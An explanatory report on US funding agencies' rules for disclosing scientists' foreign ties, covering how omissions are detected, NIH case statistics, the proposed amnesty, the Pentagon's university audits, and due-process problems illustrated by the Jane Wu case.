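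The Defense Department has gone further. Since July 2023 it has reviewed proposals for fundamental research for security risks, using a matrix that grades a scientist's foreign ties. It has also published a list of foreign institutions and talent programmes that it considers a threat. If the grade is intermediate, the department can ask for safeguards instead of rejecting the proposal. Later laws left less room for safeguards, and AAU reports that Congress has restricted the department's funding when a scientist receives support from an institution on the list. In January 2026, the department also banned collaboration with companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies, and announced more spot checks and automated vetting.

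NSF announced a similar policy on July 8, 2026. Under the *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, senior scientists may not hold a post with a listed entity or receive research support from one during their NSF award. They also may not work with the entity or its employees on the NSF-funded project. Scientists and their universities must certify this when they submit a proposal. NSF had concluded that safeguards were not enough for projects involving these entities. It planned to start the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

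The policy draws on 12 government lists, by Ohio State University's count. They name hundreds of leading Chinese universities, national laboratories and other bodies, according to a news report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The University of Rochester warned its scientists that the ban would affect work with the university's former members. For example, a professor could not write up NSF-funded results with a former student who now works at a listed university. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that breaches could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.

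Under the disclosure rules alone, Professor Hale, the imaginary chemist, could keep the summer post in Shanghai by declaring it, provided the contract was harmless. But if the Shanghai university were on one of the 12 lists, NSF's ban would force Hale to choose between the post and the NSF grant, even if the contract was harmless.

These bans came too late to explain most of the omissions that NIH found. But some scientists already stood to lose money by declaring their ties. The man with a 12-month job in America and a full-time contract abroad could not have told both employers the truth and kept both salaries. The bans create a similar problem for scientists whose foreign posts would once have caused no trouble.

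### A simple model

Suppose a scientist cares only about money. Declaring a tie costs *C*. If the scientist hides it, someone finds out with probability *p*, and the penalty is then *F*. The expected cost of hiding is *p* × *F*, so the scientist gains by hiding the tie when *C* is greater than *p* × *F*, or equivalently when the chance of detection is below *C*/*F*.

Say that being caught would cost the scientist $1 million in lost salary and grants. The figures here are invented:

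| What declaring costs the scientist | *C* | Chance of detection at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and a few questions | $2,000 | 0.2% |
| Giving up a foreign post | $100,000 | 10% |
| Giving up a post, a laboratory and a grant | $300,000 | 30% |

If investigators find 5% of hidden ties and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty for hiding a tie is $50,000. A scientist who faces only paperwork does better to declare, because that costs $2,000. A scientist who would have to give up a post worth $100,000 does better financially by hiding it, gaining $50,000 on average. Doubling the penalty to $2 million would only make the two choices equal for that scientist.

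The scientist could also resign from the foreign post before applying, which is what the agencies want. That costs the same $100,000, so it doesn't change the comparison. In practice, scientists don't know the chance of detection, many would tell the truth whatever the consequences, and most fear a small chance of ruin more than the arithmetic implies. A scientist who has misunderstood the form isn't making this calculation. Even so, the model shows a conflict between two purposes of a declaration. An agency that uses declarations to learn about foreign ties wants *C* to be low. Using them to exclude people raises *C*, so the agency then has to find many more of the hidden ties to keep people honest.

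It is too early to tell whether the bans have led scientists to hide more ties. A fall in the number of declared ties to listed universities would not be enough to show this, because the number would also fall if scientists were obeying the rules and giving those ties up.

### When institutions came forward

The same reasoning applies to correcting an old omission, except that the scientist now chooses between owning up and staying silent. NIH's figures on self-disclosure are the best evidence of when people owned up, but NIH counts a case as self-disclosed if the scientist's institution reported it, whether the scientist confessed or the university found the omission and reported it against the scientist's wishes.

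Self-disclosures made up 13% of the cases that NIH raised with institutions in 2018 and 2019 (20 of 158) and 57% from 2020 to June 2026 (65 of 115). The share rose mainly because cases from other sources fell. Valdez and colleagues describe the change as an increase in self-disclosures, but these fell from about 13 a year to about 10, counting from July 2018, when NIH began contacting institutions. Over the same periods, cases from NIH's own staff and the FBI fell from about 92 a year to fewer than 8. If those two sources had kept up their early pace, they would have produced about 590 cases after 2019, and self-disclosures would have been about 10% of the total.

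Lauer's 2021 summary makes it possible to divide the later period. By early June 2021, NIH had contacted institutions about 214 scientists, and 56 of those cases were self-disclosed. Subtracting these counts from the later ones gives:

| Period | Contacted cases | Self-disclosed | Share | Self-disclosed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 to December 2019 | 158 | 20 | 13% | 13 |
| January 2020 to early June 2021 | 56 | 36 | 64% | 25 |
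| June 2021 to June 2026 | 59 | 29 | 49% | 6 |

Institutions came forward about twice as often in 2020 and early 2021 as before, and then much less often. The last two rows are rough, because NIH seems to have reclassified some cases. Lauer counted 75 referrals from law enforcement in 2021, but the 2026 summary lists 53 from the FBI. Some of the missing 22 may have come from other law enforcement agencies, or NIH may have moved them into another category.

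Several things could explain the surge in self-disclosures. A drop in FBI referrals can raise their share of cases but not their number, and it explains little of the rise in share. If the FBI's cases are excluded, the share still rises from 17% before 2020 to 63% afterwards.

Moffitt Cancer Center, a hospital and research institute in Florida, supplied many of the self-disclosures, but NIH's wording leaves the number unclear. Valdez and colleagues write that white scientists are more common among self-disclosed cases, "but one-fifth of these" came from Moffitt. "These" could mean the 25 white scientists, which would make five from Moffitt, or all 85 self-disclosed cases, which would make 17. Even if there were 17, all after 2019, the later share without them would be 48 of 98, or 49%, still far above 13%. Moffitt matters more for the surge in numbers, because 17 cases would be nearly half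 of the 36 in the middle row.

Clearer rules may also have helped. The surge began a few months after NIH's notice of July 2019, and universities that had just learned they had to disclose laboratory space may well have rechecked their old forms. But 88% of the self-disclosed cases involved a serious violation, which is harder to put down to unclear rules, compared with 81% of the cases that NIH's staff found. This evidence is limited, because NIH's count leaves out small corrections that it didn't think worth raising with the institution. There is stronger evidence from after 2021, when self-disclosures fell even though the rules kept getting clearer as NIH introduced new certifications and the government published the common forms.

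Fear of penalties fits the timing somewhat better. In December 2019, the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle a false-claims case, which showed other institutions that they could lose money over what their scientists had left out. The Justice Department prosecuted scientists throughout the surge and ended the China Initiative in February 2022, after self-disclosures had slowed.

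But the slowdown could simply mean that universities had fewer old omissions left to report. Collins's letter of August 2018 led them to look for omissions, and a large university would need a year or more to check its scientists and investigate what it found. Most of the old cases that were easy to find would then have surfaced by 2021. Fear may have started those reviews, while the number of old omissions limited how many cases they produced. NIH's figures can't separate the two effects, but they do show that the rise from 13% to 57% is poor evidence that scientists or universities became steadily more willing to correct mistakes.

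### The amnesty proposal

In January 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that senior Justice Department officials were considering an amnesty that would let academics disclose past foreign funding without fear of punishment, and had circulated a draft. Days earlier, prosecutors had charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over alleged undisclosed ties to China. Times Higher Education's *MIT funds defence of scientist accused of undisclosed China ties* (2021) described the plan as a possible retreat from such prosecutions. Churchill reported in the South China Morning Post that the amnesty was partly meant to help the government assess the scale of overseas funding.

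The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology supported an amnesty. Its public affairs director argued that one would let worried scientists correct honest mistakes and would help remove bad actors (ASBMB, 2021). The second claim makes sense if scientists who made honest mistakes come forward, leaving investigators fewer people to pursue.

Eight Republican senators objected to the Justice Department's proposed amnesty programme for researchers in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland dated May 5, 2021. They believed the programme would launch within weeks and asked for a briefing by May 12. One of them, Rob Portman, had led the Senate's 2019 investigation of talent programmes. The senators worried about the programme's effect on more than a dozen criminal cases against researchers, and about the signal it would send to anyone thinking of hiding foreign ties in future.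 They also complained that the department had not consulted Congress, or properly consulted the inspectors general who investigate grant fraud. The letter appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Rubio & Colleagues Oppose Proposed DOJ Amnesty Program for Researchers*. The dispute threatened support for a bipartisan bill, according to The Washington Times (2021).

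The senators' best point is about future behaviour. If scientists expect another amnesty, they can hide a tie now and confess later without penalty. A one-time amnesty, limited to omissions before a fixed date, would reduce this problem but not remove it, since governments often repeat such offers. The senators were less convincing when they said the people who would benefit had broken the law "to steal U.S. taxpayer-funded research", because a scientist can commit what NIH calls a serious violation without stealing anything.

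The department does not appear to have adopted the amnesty, and it did not respond when Inside Higher Ed asked about the senators' letter. When it ended the China Initiative, it said it would move towards civil penalties for researchers who failed to disclose foreign funding, according to the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank. Scientists could therefore expect fewer criminal charges, but they had no promise of amnesty if they came forward.

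An amnesty from prosecution might not have persuaded many scientists anyway. By June 2026, NIH's 273 cases had led to only three criminal convictions, but universities had removed well over half of the scientists from NIH grants, often because they had lost or left their jobs. Suppose, in the model, that owning up costs a scientist $300,000 in lost work, and that staying silent carries a 20% chance of losing $1 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $200,000, which is $100,000 less than owning up, even if an amnesty rules out prosecution. To change that decision, NIH and the universities would have had to offer some leniency too.

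## How were undeclared ties found?

NIH staff found about half of the cases the agency raised with institutions, by comparing grant documents with what scientists had published. Universities and other institutions reported nearly a third, and the FBI supplied the rest. Published papers are a good way to find foreign posts and grants because scientists often list ties in them that they left off a form. But papers can also produce misleading matches, and they rarely reveal private contracts.

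### Who found NIH's cases

This table divides the 273 contacted cases by source. The lower rows show how often NIH found each kind of omission within each group, calculated from the counts that Valdez and colleagues give:

| | NIH staff | Scientist's institution | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted cases | 135 | 85 | 53 |
| Share of the 273 | 49.5% | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| Undisclosed affiliation | 83% | 88% | 96% |
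| Undisclosed grant support | 73% | 68% | 77% |
| Undisclosed talent award | 37% | 48% | 92% |
| Undisclosed equity, patent or other financial interest | 16% | 27% | 19% |
| Any serious violation | 81% | 88% | 96% |

NIH's summary gives different percentages for serious violations: 40.3% for staff, 27.5% for institutions and 18.7% for the FBI. These are shares of all 273 cases, so reading them as success rates would put the three sources in the wrong order.

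The FBI's 96% doesn't show that its tips were more reliable than the others, because NIH had already screened all these cases. NIH dropped 448 of the 721 allegations without contacting an institution, and its summary doesn't break those down by source. If the FBI had sent 150 names and NIH had dropped 97, for example, the 51 serious violations would be 34% of the FBI's tips. The gap may also narrow as NIH finishes its work. Twelve of the staff cases were still open in June 2026, and if all of them ended in a serious violation, the staff's 81% would rise to 90%.

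The largest difference in the table is in talent awards, which NIH found in 92% of the FBI's cases and 37% of its own staff's. NIH does not explain where the FBI got its leads. The agents may have been looking specifically for members of Chinese talent programmes, since all 53 of their cases concerned China. That would also help explain the 96%, because NIH counts any undeclared talent award as a serious violation. Staff who worked from published papers were less likely to see such an award, although some scientists mentioned theirs in print.

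Institutions found undeclared equity and patents somewhat more often than NIH's staff did, though the numbers are small (23 cases against 21). Universities collect their own forms on financial interests and can ask an employee about a company directly, while someone reading scientific papers may never learn that the company exists.

### From a published paper to a confirmed omission

Scientific papers are useful for checking a declaration because the author line gives each author's institutions and the acknowledgements name the grants that paid for the work. Many funders require an acknowledgement, and foreign universities like to be named on good papers. A scientist who hides a foreign post from a US agency may therefore still have to list it in a published paper.

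NSF's guidelines for research security analytics (NSF, 2023) describe in detail how it makes the comparison. They list three kinds of mismatch: institutions that appear on a scientist's papers but not in the proposal, funders that appear in the acknowledgements but not under current and pending support, and US patents missing from the scientist's annual reports. In 2021 and 2022 NSF took the papers from Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases, and the patents from the US Patent and Trademark Office. It wrote its own searches instead of buying a screening product.

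A mismatch then goes through several steps:

1. **Matching the person.** NSF checks that the author and the grant holder are the same person, using names, email addresses, departments, institutions or a persistent identifier.
2. **Human review.** A member of staff looks at the match. NSF may not report anyone or act against them on the strength of an unchecked computer result.
3. **A letter to the university.** NSF writes to the office that manages the university's grants and asks for an answer within 30 days. The letter states that this is only a check, and that the university should do nothing yet except provide information. NSF does not contact the scientist.
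4. **The university's answer.** The university can supply an explanation or documents, such as the contract for a foreign post. If it disagrees with the scientist about the facts, NSF encourages it to report the dispute.
5. **Confirmation.** NSF treats the mismatch as verified only if the university or NSF's inspector general confirms it. NSF can then take the matter to its lawyers, its grants office, the inspector general or other agencies.

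The fourth step matters because a paper shows that a tie existed but usually not what it involved. An author line that names a university in Wuhan could reflect an unpaid title, a summer post or a full-time job with a laboratory. The contract can show which it was, and whether the scientist had promised the same months to two employers.

NSF calls all this verification and leaves investigation to its inspector general, who can issue subpoenas and carry out searches. NIH also approaches the institution first. Its decision matrix, released in August 2024, describes when NIH will ask the institution for more information and when a declared tie needs safeguards (NIH, 2026).

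### A case from NSF's files

On its research security page, NSF describes a case in which its inspector general received information that a scientific paper's abstract cited an NSF award but listed only authors from foreign organisations. One of those authors was the award's principal investigator, who was on the faculty of an American institution.

The other details came from public information. Within a short period, NSF funded the scientist's proposal, a foreign talent programme selected the scientist, and the scientist took extended leave to visit family abroad. The dates of the leave matched those of a foreign appointment. During the same period, the scientist returned to the United States to serve on an NSF panel. The scientist had not declared the appointment or any foreign support to NSF or the American employer.

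The matching dates are much harder to explain innocently than any one fact alone. Many people visit family abroad, and an author might list only one of two affiliations by mistake. When the inspector general subpoenaed information about outside employment, the scientist refused to provide it, citing restrictions imposed by the foreign employer. So, by NSF's account, investigators established that the post existed without the scientist describing its terms.

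The award number connected a paper by apparently foreign authors to an American grant. If the scientist had left NSF out of the acknowledgements, as some talent contracts require, the abstract would have been much less useful to investigators.

Three other cases published by NSF began in different ways. One started with information, some of it public, that a scientist belonged to a talent programme and taught at a foreign institution. Another started with a report that a professor's company kept poor records of its federal grants, and the professor's talent programme contract only became available at trial. In the third, the inspector general found several undeclared foreign affiliations, while a scientific association investigated the same person over complaints from its members. NSF chose these cases to teach scientists about the rules, so they aren't a representative sample, but they suggest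 that investigators sometimes discovered foreign ties while looking into something else.

### Which agencies check without an allegation?

Federal agencies differ in whether they look for mismatches before anyone reports a problem. GAO reported in January that the Defense Department and NSF do, using public and commercial data. The Department of Energy assesses the risk of each funding opportunity before announcing it, and uses that assessment in its reviews before selection and throughout the project. NASA and NIH carry out reviews when someone, such as a whistleblower, university official or law enforcement officer, suspects or reports improper foreign influence.

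GAO was more critical of NIH in October, because NIH generally does not check declarations against outside sources unless it receives an allegation. GAO objected that foreign interference often involves conflicts that scientists have not disclosed, which an agency that relies on disclosures may miss. GAO thought it important for NIH to work out when extra controls, such as verification, are needed.

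GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* gives NIH's side, reporting that the agency reviews disclosures throughout the life of an award. Both accounts can be true, because an official can read a form carefully and ask about a declared post in Beijing without searching for posts that the form leaves out.

GAO's finding is harder to reconcile with the 135 cases that NIH staff found by comparing grant documents with publications. NIH raised 96 of those cases with institutions in 2018 and 2019, but only 39 from January 2020 to June 2026. A likely explanation is that staff made many such comparisons when the campaign began and far fewer afterwards, so GAO may be describing the later period. Alternatively, staff may have kept looking but found less because more scientists declared their ties. NIH does not publish the number of declarations that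 its staff compared with papers each year, which would help to tell which explanation is right.

### NSF's limits on searching

NSF lets only one office, led by its chief of research security strategy and policy, search for undeclared ties. Programme officers may not search, but they may report something they come across in their ordinary work. NSF gives the example of an officer who is browsing a journal and sees a grant holder listed at an unfamiliar foreign university. Programme officers may not let security concerns decide whether a proposal has scientific merit.

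The guidelines prohibit the office from searching by nationality, citizenship or names common in a particular country. It could not, for example, pick out everyone with a doctorate from a French university and check their forms for omissions. It may compare all the participants in a programme, select awards by research topic, or search a whole year's awards for scientists who published with institutions in a country of concern.

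That last search selects people by their collaborators instead of their origins, but the two criteria may overlap considerably, since scientists who trained in China may be more likely to have co-authors there. NSF's rules prevent the crudest kind of profiling but don't ensure that every group is equally likely to face a query. GAO found that none of the five agencies it examined had assessed whether its safeguards provided reasonable assurance against discrimination.

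NSF has also been testing a broader review called TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency). Staff assess applicants' current posts and research support, check whether they have complied with disclosure requirements, and consider whether the research could have national security uses. A scientist who has declared everything can therefore still face questions.

NSF announced a pilot security review of quantum-related proposals, starting in fiscal year 2025. The review takes place after experts have judged a proposal's scientific merit, according to Stony Brook University's *NSF RiskMatrix*. NSF planned to use the pilot to study the burden on institutions, fairness and delays to awards. Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024) reports that NSF intended to extend the review to other key technologies, including AI and machine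 learning.

In the pilot, the research security staff flag a concern and ask the institution for more information if they need it. According to the American Institute of Physics, a team of five or six people from across NSF then decides whether the project needs a plan to reduce the risk, and NSF negotiates that plan with the institution. Rebecca Keiser, then head of NSF's research security office, said some security risks were obvious, such as a quantum computer that could break standard encryption. NSF mostly funds early-stage research, whose possible uses are often less clear.

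TRUST was still a pilot when GAO reported in January 2026. NSF had not specified which risk factors or risk levels it would use. It had no separate appeals process for TRUST, though officials expected to rely on NSF's existing processes. They told GAO that they were handling safeguards case by case and did not yet have enough information to write firm rules. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it means applicants cannot predict which declared ties will cause trouble.

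### The Pentagon's audits of 30 universities

The Defense Department tried another approach in 2026, when it told universities to search their own records. On July 23 it published an updated list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it considers a threat to US-funded research, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On August 17 it ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties to those institutions.

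The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told the universities to examine their academic, financial and research collaborations. They also had to look for ties to renamed Confucius Institutes, which are language and culture centres backed by the Chinese government. To be eligible for future federal research funding, each university had to assess whether the collaborations exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, end problematic partnerships and report back by August 31.

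The department announced the results on October 19. All 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the ties they identified and taken more than 80 "termination-related" actions, according to the news report *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities of Concern* (2026). Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list. The department's research chief, Emil Michael, said it had worked successfully with all 30 universities to end relationships with malign foreign entities.

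*DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* (Custer, 2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of 17 of the universities' letters. Many universities had already planned to end the programmes, or replied that the partnerships involved no sensitive technology. Six of the 17 intended to keep at least some of their ties to Chinese institutions. The department could still call those ties mitigated if it had accepted safeguards short of ending them, but "cut ties" would then overstate the outcome.

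Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the terminated programmes 80 new "propaganda cells" with a mission to steal intellectual property. The department's statement about the results does not support that. It counts actions that universities took, some only as precautions, and does not classify 80 organisations by purpose.

The audits also provide little information about undeclared personal ties. Universities had two weeks, which is long enough to search a list of formal partnerships but not to check what every professor does in the summer. The department has not said how many of the 80 or so actions involved a tie previously unknown to it or the university. An exchange agreement that a university had announced on its own website would count the same as a secret one. The threat to funding gave universities a reason to drop harmless partnerships, so the number of terminations is a poor measure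 of how much wrongdoing the universities found.

### Misleading matches

Publication databases make it possible to search for foreign ties across American science. In *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science* (October 2026), a study from the research technology company Digital Science, Xueying Han examined more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support. Han compared the institutions of about 1.9 million researchers with US affiliations on these papers against the US and allied governments' lists of restricted entities.

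Only 2% of the researchers had both a US and a restricted-entity affiliation in the same year. Of those with both, 48.2% held the US post for 24 months or less. The company puts the number of these short-term researchers at 14,549, which implies that about 30,000 people had both kinds of affiliation. That is 1.6% of the 1.9 million researchers, which rounds to the reported 2%.

Han compared papers with government lists, not with declarations, so these 30,000 people may not have hidden anything. Many may have declared both posts. Others may never have had to file, since the rules mainly cover senior scientists and this group probably includes many visiting scholars and junior researchers. Some may have left an institution before a government restricted it. A search that returns 30,000 names in a decade gives officials far more people to check than NIH's 273 cases, and most could be false alarms.

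The method is also weak on short visits. Researchers working in the United States usually list their American host on their papers, so a previous post at a restricted university may not appear there. If a physicist comes from such a university for 18 months and publishes two papers that list only the host, an official would have to look up the physicist's older work to find the earlier post.

The company has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a screening tool, which its product sheet, Dimensions (2024), advertises as a way to "verify disclosures". Han also recommends that institutions screen all researchers consistently. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and some of the results are reassuring. The share of federally supported papers with a restricted-entity affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025, and Han argues for checks proportionate to risk rather than broad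 limits on collaboration.

Mistaken identity is a more basic problem, especially because many different Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet. NSF's rules accept a match on any one of several combinations, including a first name and surname plus the department or institution, or a persistent identifier alone. Two chemists called Wei Zhang at the same university would match on name and institution, and one of them could be questioned about the other's post in Nanjing. An identifier would separate them, provided that both chemists use one and the journal prints it.

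The same rules can miss the right person when a scientist publishes only under a foreign affiliation and email address, because the name may be the only detail that matches the grant file. This was a problem in NSF's published case, where the abstract listed the principal investigator only under a foreign organisation.

Old affiliations can also look like omissions. Suppose Professor Hale's honorary title in Milan lapsed in 2022, but a slow journal published a paper in 2024 still listing Milan as an affiliation. When Hale applies to NSF in September 2026, Hale does not have to list the title on the form, because it ended more than three years earlier. A computer that compares the form with recent papers would flag the missing title anyway. The university could clear this up quickly by checking the dates, which is a good reason for NSF to ask the university before anyone acts.

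Acknowledgements cause similar confusion. A paper with ten authors may list a dozen funders without matching grants to authors, so a simple search could attribute one co-author's money from a Chinese agency to all ten. Even genuine collaboration may be of little concern. Under the Department of War's decision matrix, joint papers and patents are useful evidence of risk, but they are not enough on their own to deny funding for fundamental research.

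### Ties that never reach a journal

Some of the most valuable ties do not appear in publications. In one scenario that Lauer described in 2021, a scientist had a $20 million foreign company. That scientist would be hard to catch by reading author lines, because owning a company does not require publishing with it. Private consulting, an unpublished project or a contract that has not yet produced results would be equally hard to find. NSF's patent search has a narrower gap. The database it listed contains only US filings, so it would miss an invention patented only in China.

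Universities can find some of these ties in records that a funding agency does not normally see, such as leave requests, travel claims and outside-work forms. NSF also requires universities to report each year current financial support of $50,000 or more from sources associated with a country of concern. Officials could compare those reports with scientists' declarations, but a foreign employer that pays a professor directly might not appear in either. Investigators then depend on someone who knows about the arrangement, such as a colleague or former student, or on a subpoena that the scientist obeys.

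## What happened when funders and universities handled the omissions?

Universities and NIH imposed nearly all the penalties in NIH's cases. Of the 273 scientists whose institutions NIH contacted, 122 lost or left their jobs, while prosecutors won criminal convictions against three. Outcomes therefore depended heavily on how each university treated its employee, and scientists had few ways to contest the result themselves.

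### From allegation to decision

NIH's *Process for Handling Allegations Related to Foreign Interference* gives the standard steps. Suppose Professor Hale, the imaginary chemist with a summer post in Shanghai, has an NIH grant but left the post and its $150,000 research grant off the forms. An NIH official then notices the Shanghai university in the author line of one of Hale's papers.

Staff in NIH's Office of Extramural Research, which oversees grants to outside institutions, first check whether NIH money is involved, whether they have enough verifiable information to proceed, and what Hale has already told NIH. Most allegations go no further, but if this one does, NIH's deputy director for extramural research writes to Hale's university, usually to its vice president for research.

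In the letter, NIH reminds the university of the disclosure rules and asks for the application, award notice and progress reports for the Shanghai grant, in the original language and in English, along with every contract for Hale's foreign post. The university has 30 to 60 days to reply. It must get most of these documents from Hale or from Hale's email, so its own inquiry begins at this point. NIH leaves that inquiry to the university, and the published steps don't include NIH hearing from Hale directly.

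When the reply arrives, NIH staff check whether the Shanghai project overlaps with the NIH project in science, budget or Hale's time. They also check whether Hale told the university about any financial interests, and whether NIH had approved any part of its project that took place abroad. NIH can then ask the university to name a new project leader, hold back a pending award, restrict funds, attach conditions to the grant or ask for money back. It can also refer Hale to the inspector general or for debarment, a ban on federal funding for a set period.

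According to GAO, a group of officials reviews any decision as severe as ending a grant before NIH acts. The group includes the deputy director (who signed the letter), NIH's chief research integrity official, a government lawyer and the staff who handled the allegation. GAO counts the review as a safeguard against discrimination. It stops one official from deciding alone, but the people who built the case also take part in the review. If NIH ends the grant without the university's agreement, the university can appeal to a board at NIH's parent department.

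### The decision matrix

The matrix that NIH published in August 2024 is a decision tree that sorts foreign ties by whether safeguards are required, recommended or unnecessary. The factors include membership of a malign talent programme, foreign funding and foreign affiliations. If the problem is a financial interest, the scientist may have to disclose it publicly, change the research plan, or reduce or sell the stake.

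Now suppose that Hale had declared everything. Hale has both a foreign post and foreign funding, so NIH would probably ask the university for details. If the contract makes the programme malign, NIH cannot fund Hale. If the programme is harmless, the main concerns are money and time. For example, if Hale has promised 11 months of work a year in the United States and two in Shanghai, Hale must give up at least one month. If the commitments fit within 12 months and the two grants pay for different experiments, NIH could decide that no safeguards are needed.

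Hale commits a serious violation by leaving the Shanghai grant off the form, even if declaring it would have caused no trouble. The overlap with the NIH grant still matters because it affects whether NIH asks for its money back.

The matrix makes NIH's decisions easier to predict, but NIH published it only after contacting institutions about more than 250 of the 273 scientists. Nearly all the scientists had made their declarations without a published guide to how NIH would judge their foreign ties.

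### Jobs, grants and repayments

The outcomes to June 12, 2026 come from the counts that Valdez and colleagues give. The last three columns show how often each outcome occurred among cases from each source:

| Outcome | All 273 cases | Found by NIH staff | Reported by institution | Referred by FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed or resigned | 122 (44.7%) | 35% | 54% | 55% |
| Excluded from NIH grants by the institution | 57 (20.9%) | 27% | 15% | 13% |
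| Off NIH grants for either reason | 179 (65.6%) | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Removed from NIH peer review | 214 (78.4%) | 73% | 84% | 85% |

NIH controls who leads its projects and who reviews applications, but only the employer can dismiss a professor. NIH counts dismissals and resignations together, so its figures don't show how many people resigned under pressure and how many left for a better post. Exclusion from grants is usually milder than dismissal, because the scientist stays employed and the institution may lift the exclusion later. But a biomedical researcher who depends on NIH money may still be unable to keep a laboratory going.

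Scientists lost their jobs more often when their own institution had reported them (54%) than when NIH staff had found the omission (35%). Universities may have mainly reported cases in which they had already decided to act. Either way, these figures would not reassure a scientist deciding whether to admit an omission to their university.

Some scientists kept their grants despite a serious violation. NIH found serious violations by 236 scientists, but only 179 were removed from its grants, so at least 57 stayed on. Even if all 26 open reviews end in removal, at least 31 will have stayed on. GAO, whose count differs slightly, found that NIH or the institution took action in 223 of 264 cases with a violation, but not in the other 41. Those 41 may include minor violations that needed only a corrected form, and cases that NIH had not finished.

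The government received repayments, or agreements to repay, in 55 cases, for a total of $39.6 million:

| How the government secured repayment | Cases | Total | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department action | 6 | $17.7 million | $2.9 million |
| Administrative means | 49 | $21.9 million | $450,000 |

The six Justice Department cases are probably the three criminal convictions and three civil settlements that NIH lists. All three settlements were with institutions, two with the Van Andel Research Institute and one with the Cleveland Clinic. The institution is also the legal recipient of an ordinary NIH grant, so it would normally be the one to refund the money in an administrative case. A university can therefore lose a large sum because one employee left something off a form, even if it did not know about the omission.

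The three criminal convictions amount to about 1% of the contacted cases. Roughly 40 scientists lost or left their jobs for every conviction, so a study of the court cases alone would miss most of the punishment.

### Due process

Universities usually answer allegations, because they applied for the grants and hold them. But Hale's university may have hundreds of other NIH grants, and replacing Hale is a quick way to show NIH that it takes the rules seriously. People GAO interviewed said that institutions may put their relationship with a funding agency ahead of defending a scientist. One of them added that universities' appeals often lack due process, partly because scientists do not get enough information to dispute the accusation. GAO spoke to seven universities and seven professional and civil society groups, so its interviews do not show how common these problems are.

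NIH officials told GAO that scientists can use the agency's appeals process without going through their institution, but that nobody had ever done so. Some scientists may not have known they could. A bigger obstacle is that there may be no NIH decision to appeal. If NIH sends a letter and the university responds by taking Hale off the grant, the university made the decision that hurt Hale. Scientists do have rights of their own when an agency refers them for suspension or debarment, so they have more protection against these formal penalties than against being quietly replaced by their employer.

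NASA gives the institution more time to contest a case. It will not suspend or end a grant until the institution has used up its appeals, including court review. Unlike NIH, the Defense and Energy departments had not finalised written procedures for handling allegations when GAO checked in August 2025.

Universities did not always hear from scientists before dismissing them. In May 2019, Emory University in Atlanta dismissed Li Xiao-Jiang, a neuroscientist who had worked there for 23 years, while he was travelling in China. It also dismissed his wife, Li Shihua, who led the laboratory with him. Emory accused them of failing to disclose funding and ties in China. In the news report *Terminated Emory researcher disputes university’s allegations about China ties* (2019), he said that Emory gave them no notice and no opportunity to respond to "unverified accusations". He later became one of the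 three scientists on NIH's list with criminal convictions. His complaint isn't evidence that he was innocent, but his conviction doesn't make the process fair, because Emory would have needed a hearing to identify someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Jane Wu and Northwestern University

Jane Wu, a neuroscientist, came to the United States from China in the 1980s, became a citizen in 2000 and joined Northwestern University's medical school in 2005. The most detailed public account of her case is the Estate of Dr. Jane Wu's *Complaint* (2025), which her daughter, as executor, filed against the university. It gives only the estate's side, and Feng (2026), a reporter for National Public Radio, writes that Northwestern denies the allegations.

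According to the estate, two deans called Wu to a meeting on January 29, 2019, with a few hours' notice. They told her about an NIH inquiry and asked her to write an account of her activities in China, which she said the university had already approved. That December, her department chair told her that her NIH grants would be put on hold. In January 2020 she agreed to a search of her computers and emails and wrote another statement.

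In October 2020, Northwestern barred her from applying for new grants and began to reassign her existing ones to two colleagues. The estate says both colleagues agreed in writing that this was temporary, but that she never got the grants back. In July 2023, a lawyer for the university told her that NIH had let Northwestern either propose a new leader for one remaining grant or ask for a "bilateral termination", which would end the grant by agreement. Northwestern chose the termination. The grant had been due to end on June 30, but the estate argues that Northwestern could have sought an extension. Because Northwestern agreed to end the grant, NIH did not have to make a unilateral decision, which a university can appeal.

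On December 17, 2023, almost five years after the first meeting, the dean wrote to Wu that the NIH investigation had ended but that "there will be no exoneration letter forthcoming from NIH". Before she could apply to NIH again, she had to complete training on conflicts of interest, research conduct and reporting inventions. Her department chair would then have to review all her applications for two years. The dean also classed her as "research inactive" because she had not sought other funding during the investigation, and began to cut her salary by 10% a year. The cuts would stop when she won new funding or her pay fell to $90,000.

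Northwestern closed part of Wu's laboratory in February 2024. On May 2, her chair forwarded a message from Lauer at NIH, who understood that Wu was "in good standing" at Northwestern and therefore eligible for a senior role on NIH projects. Six days later, the chair told her that the school would close the rest of the laboratory. The dean confirmed this on May 13, writing that the school needed the space for other researchers. Wu asked him to let her team stay, because she was preparing an NIH application due on June 5, but the estate says he did not respond.

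The estate alleges that university and city police removed Wu from her office in handcuffs on May 23 and took her to a psychiatric unit, where she stayed until June 6. She died by suicide on July 10, 2024, aged 60. The estate claims that discrimination by the university was a substantial factor in her death.

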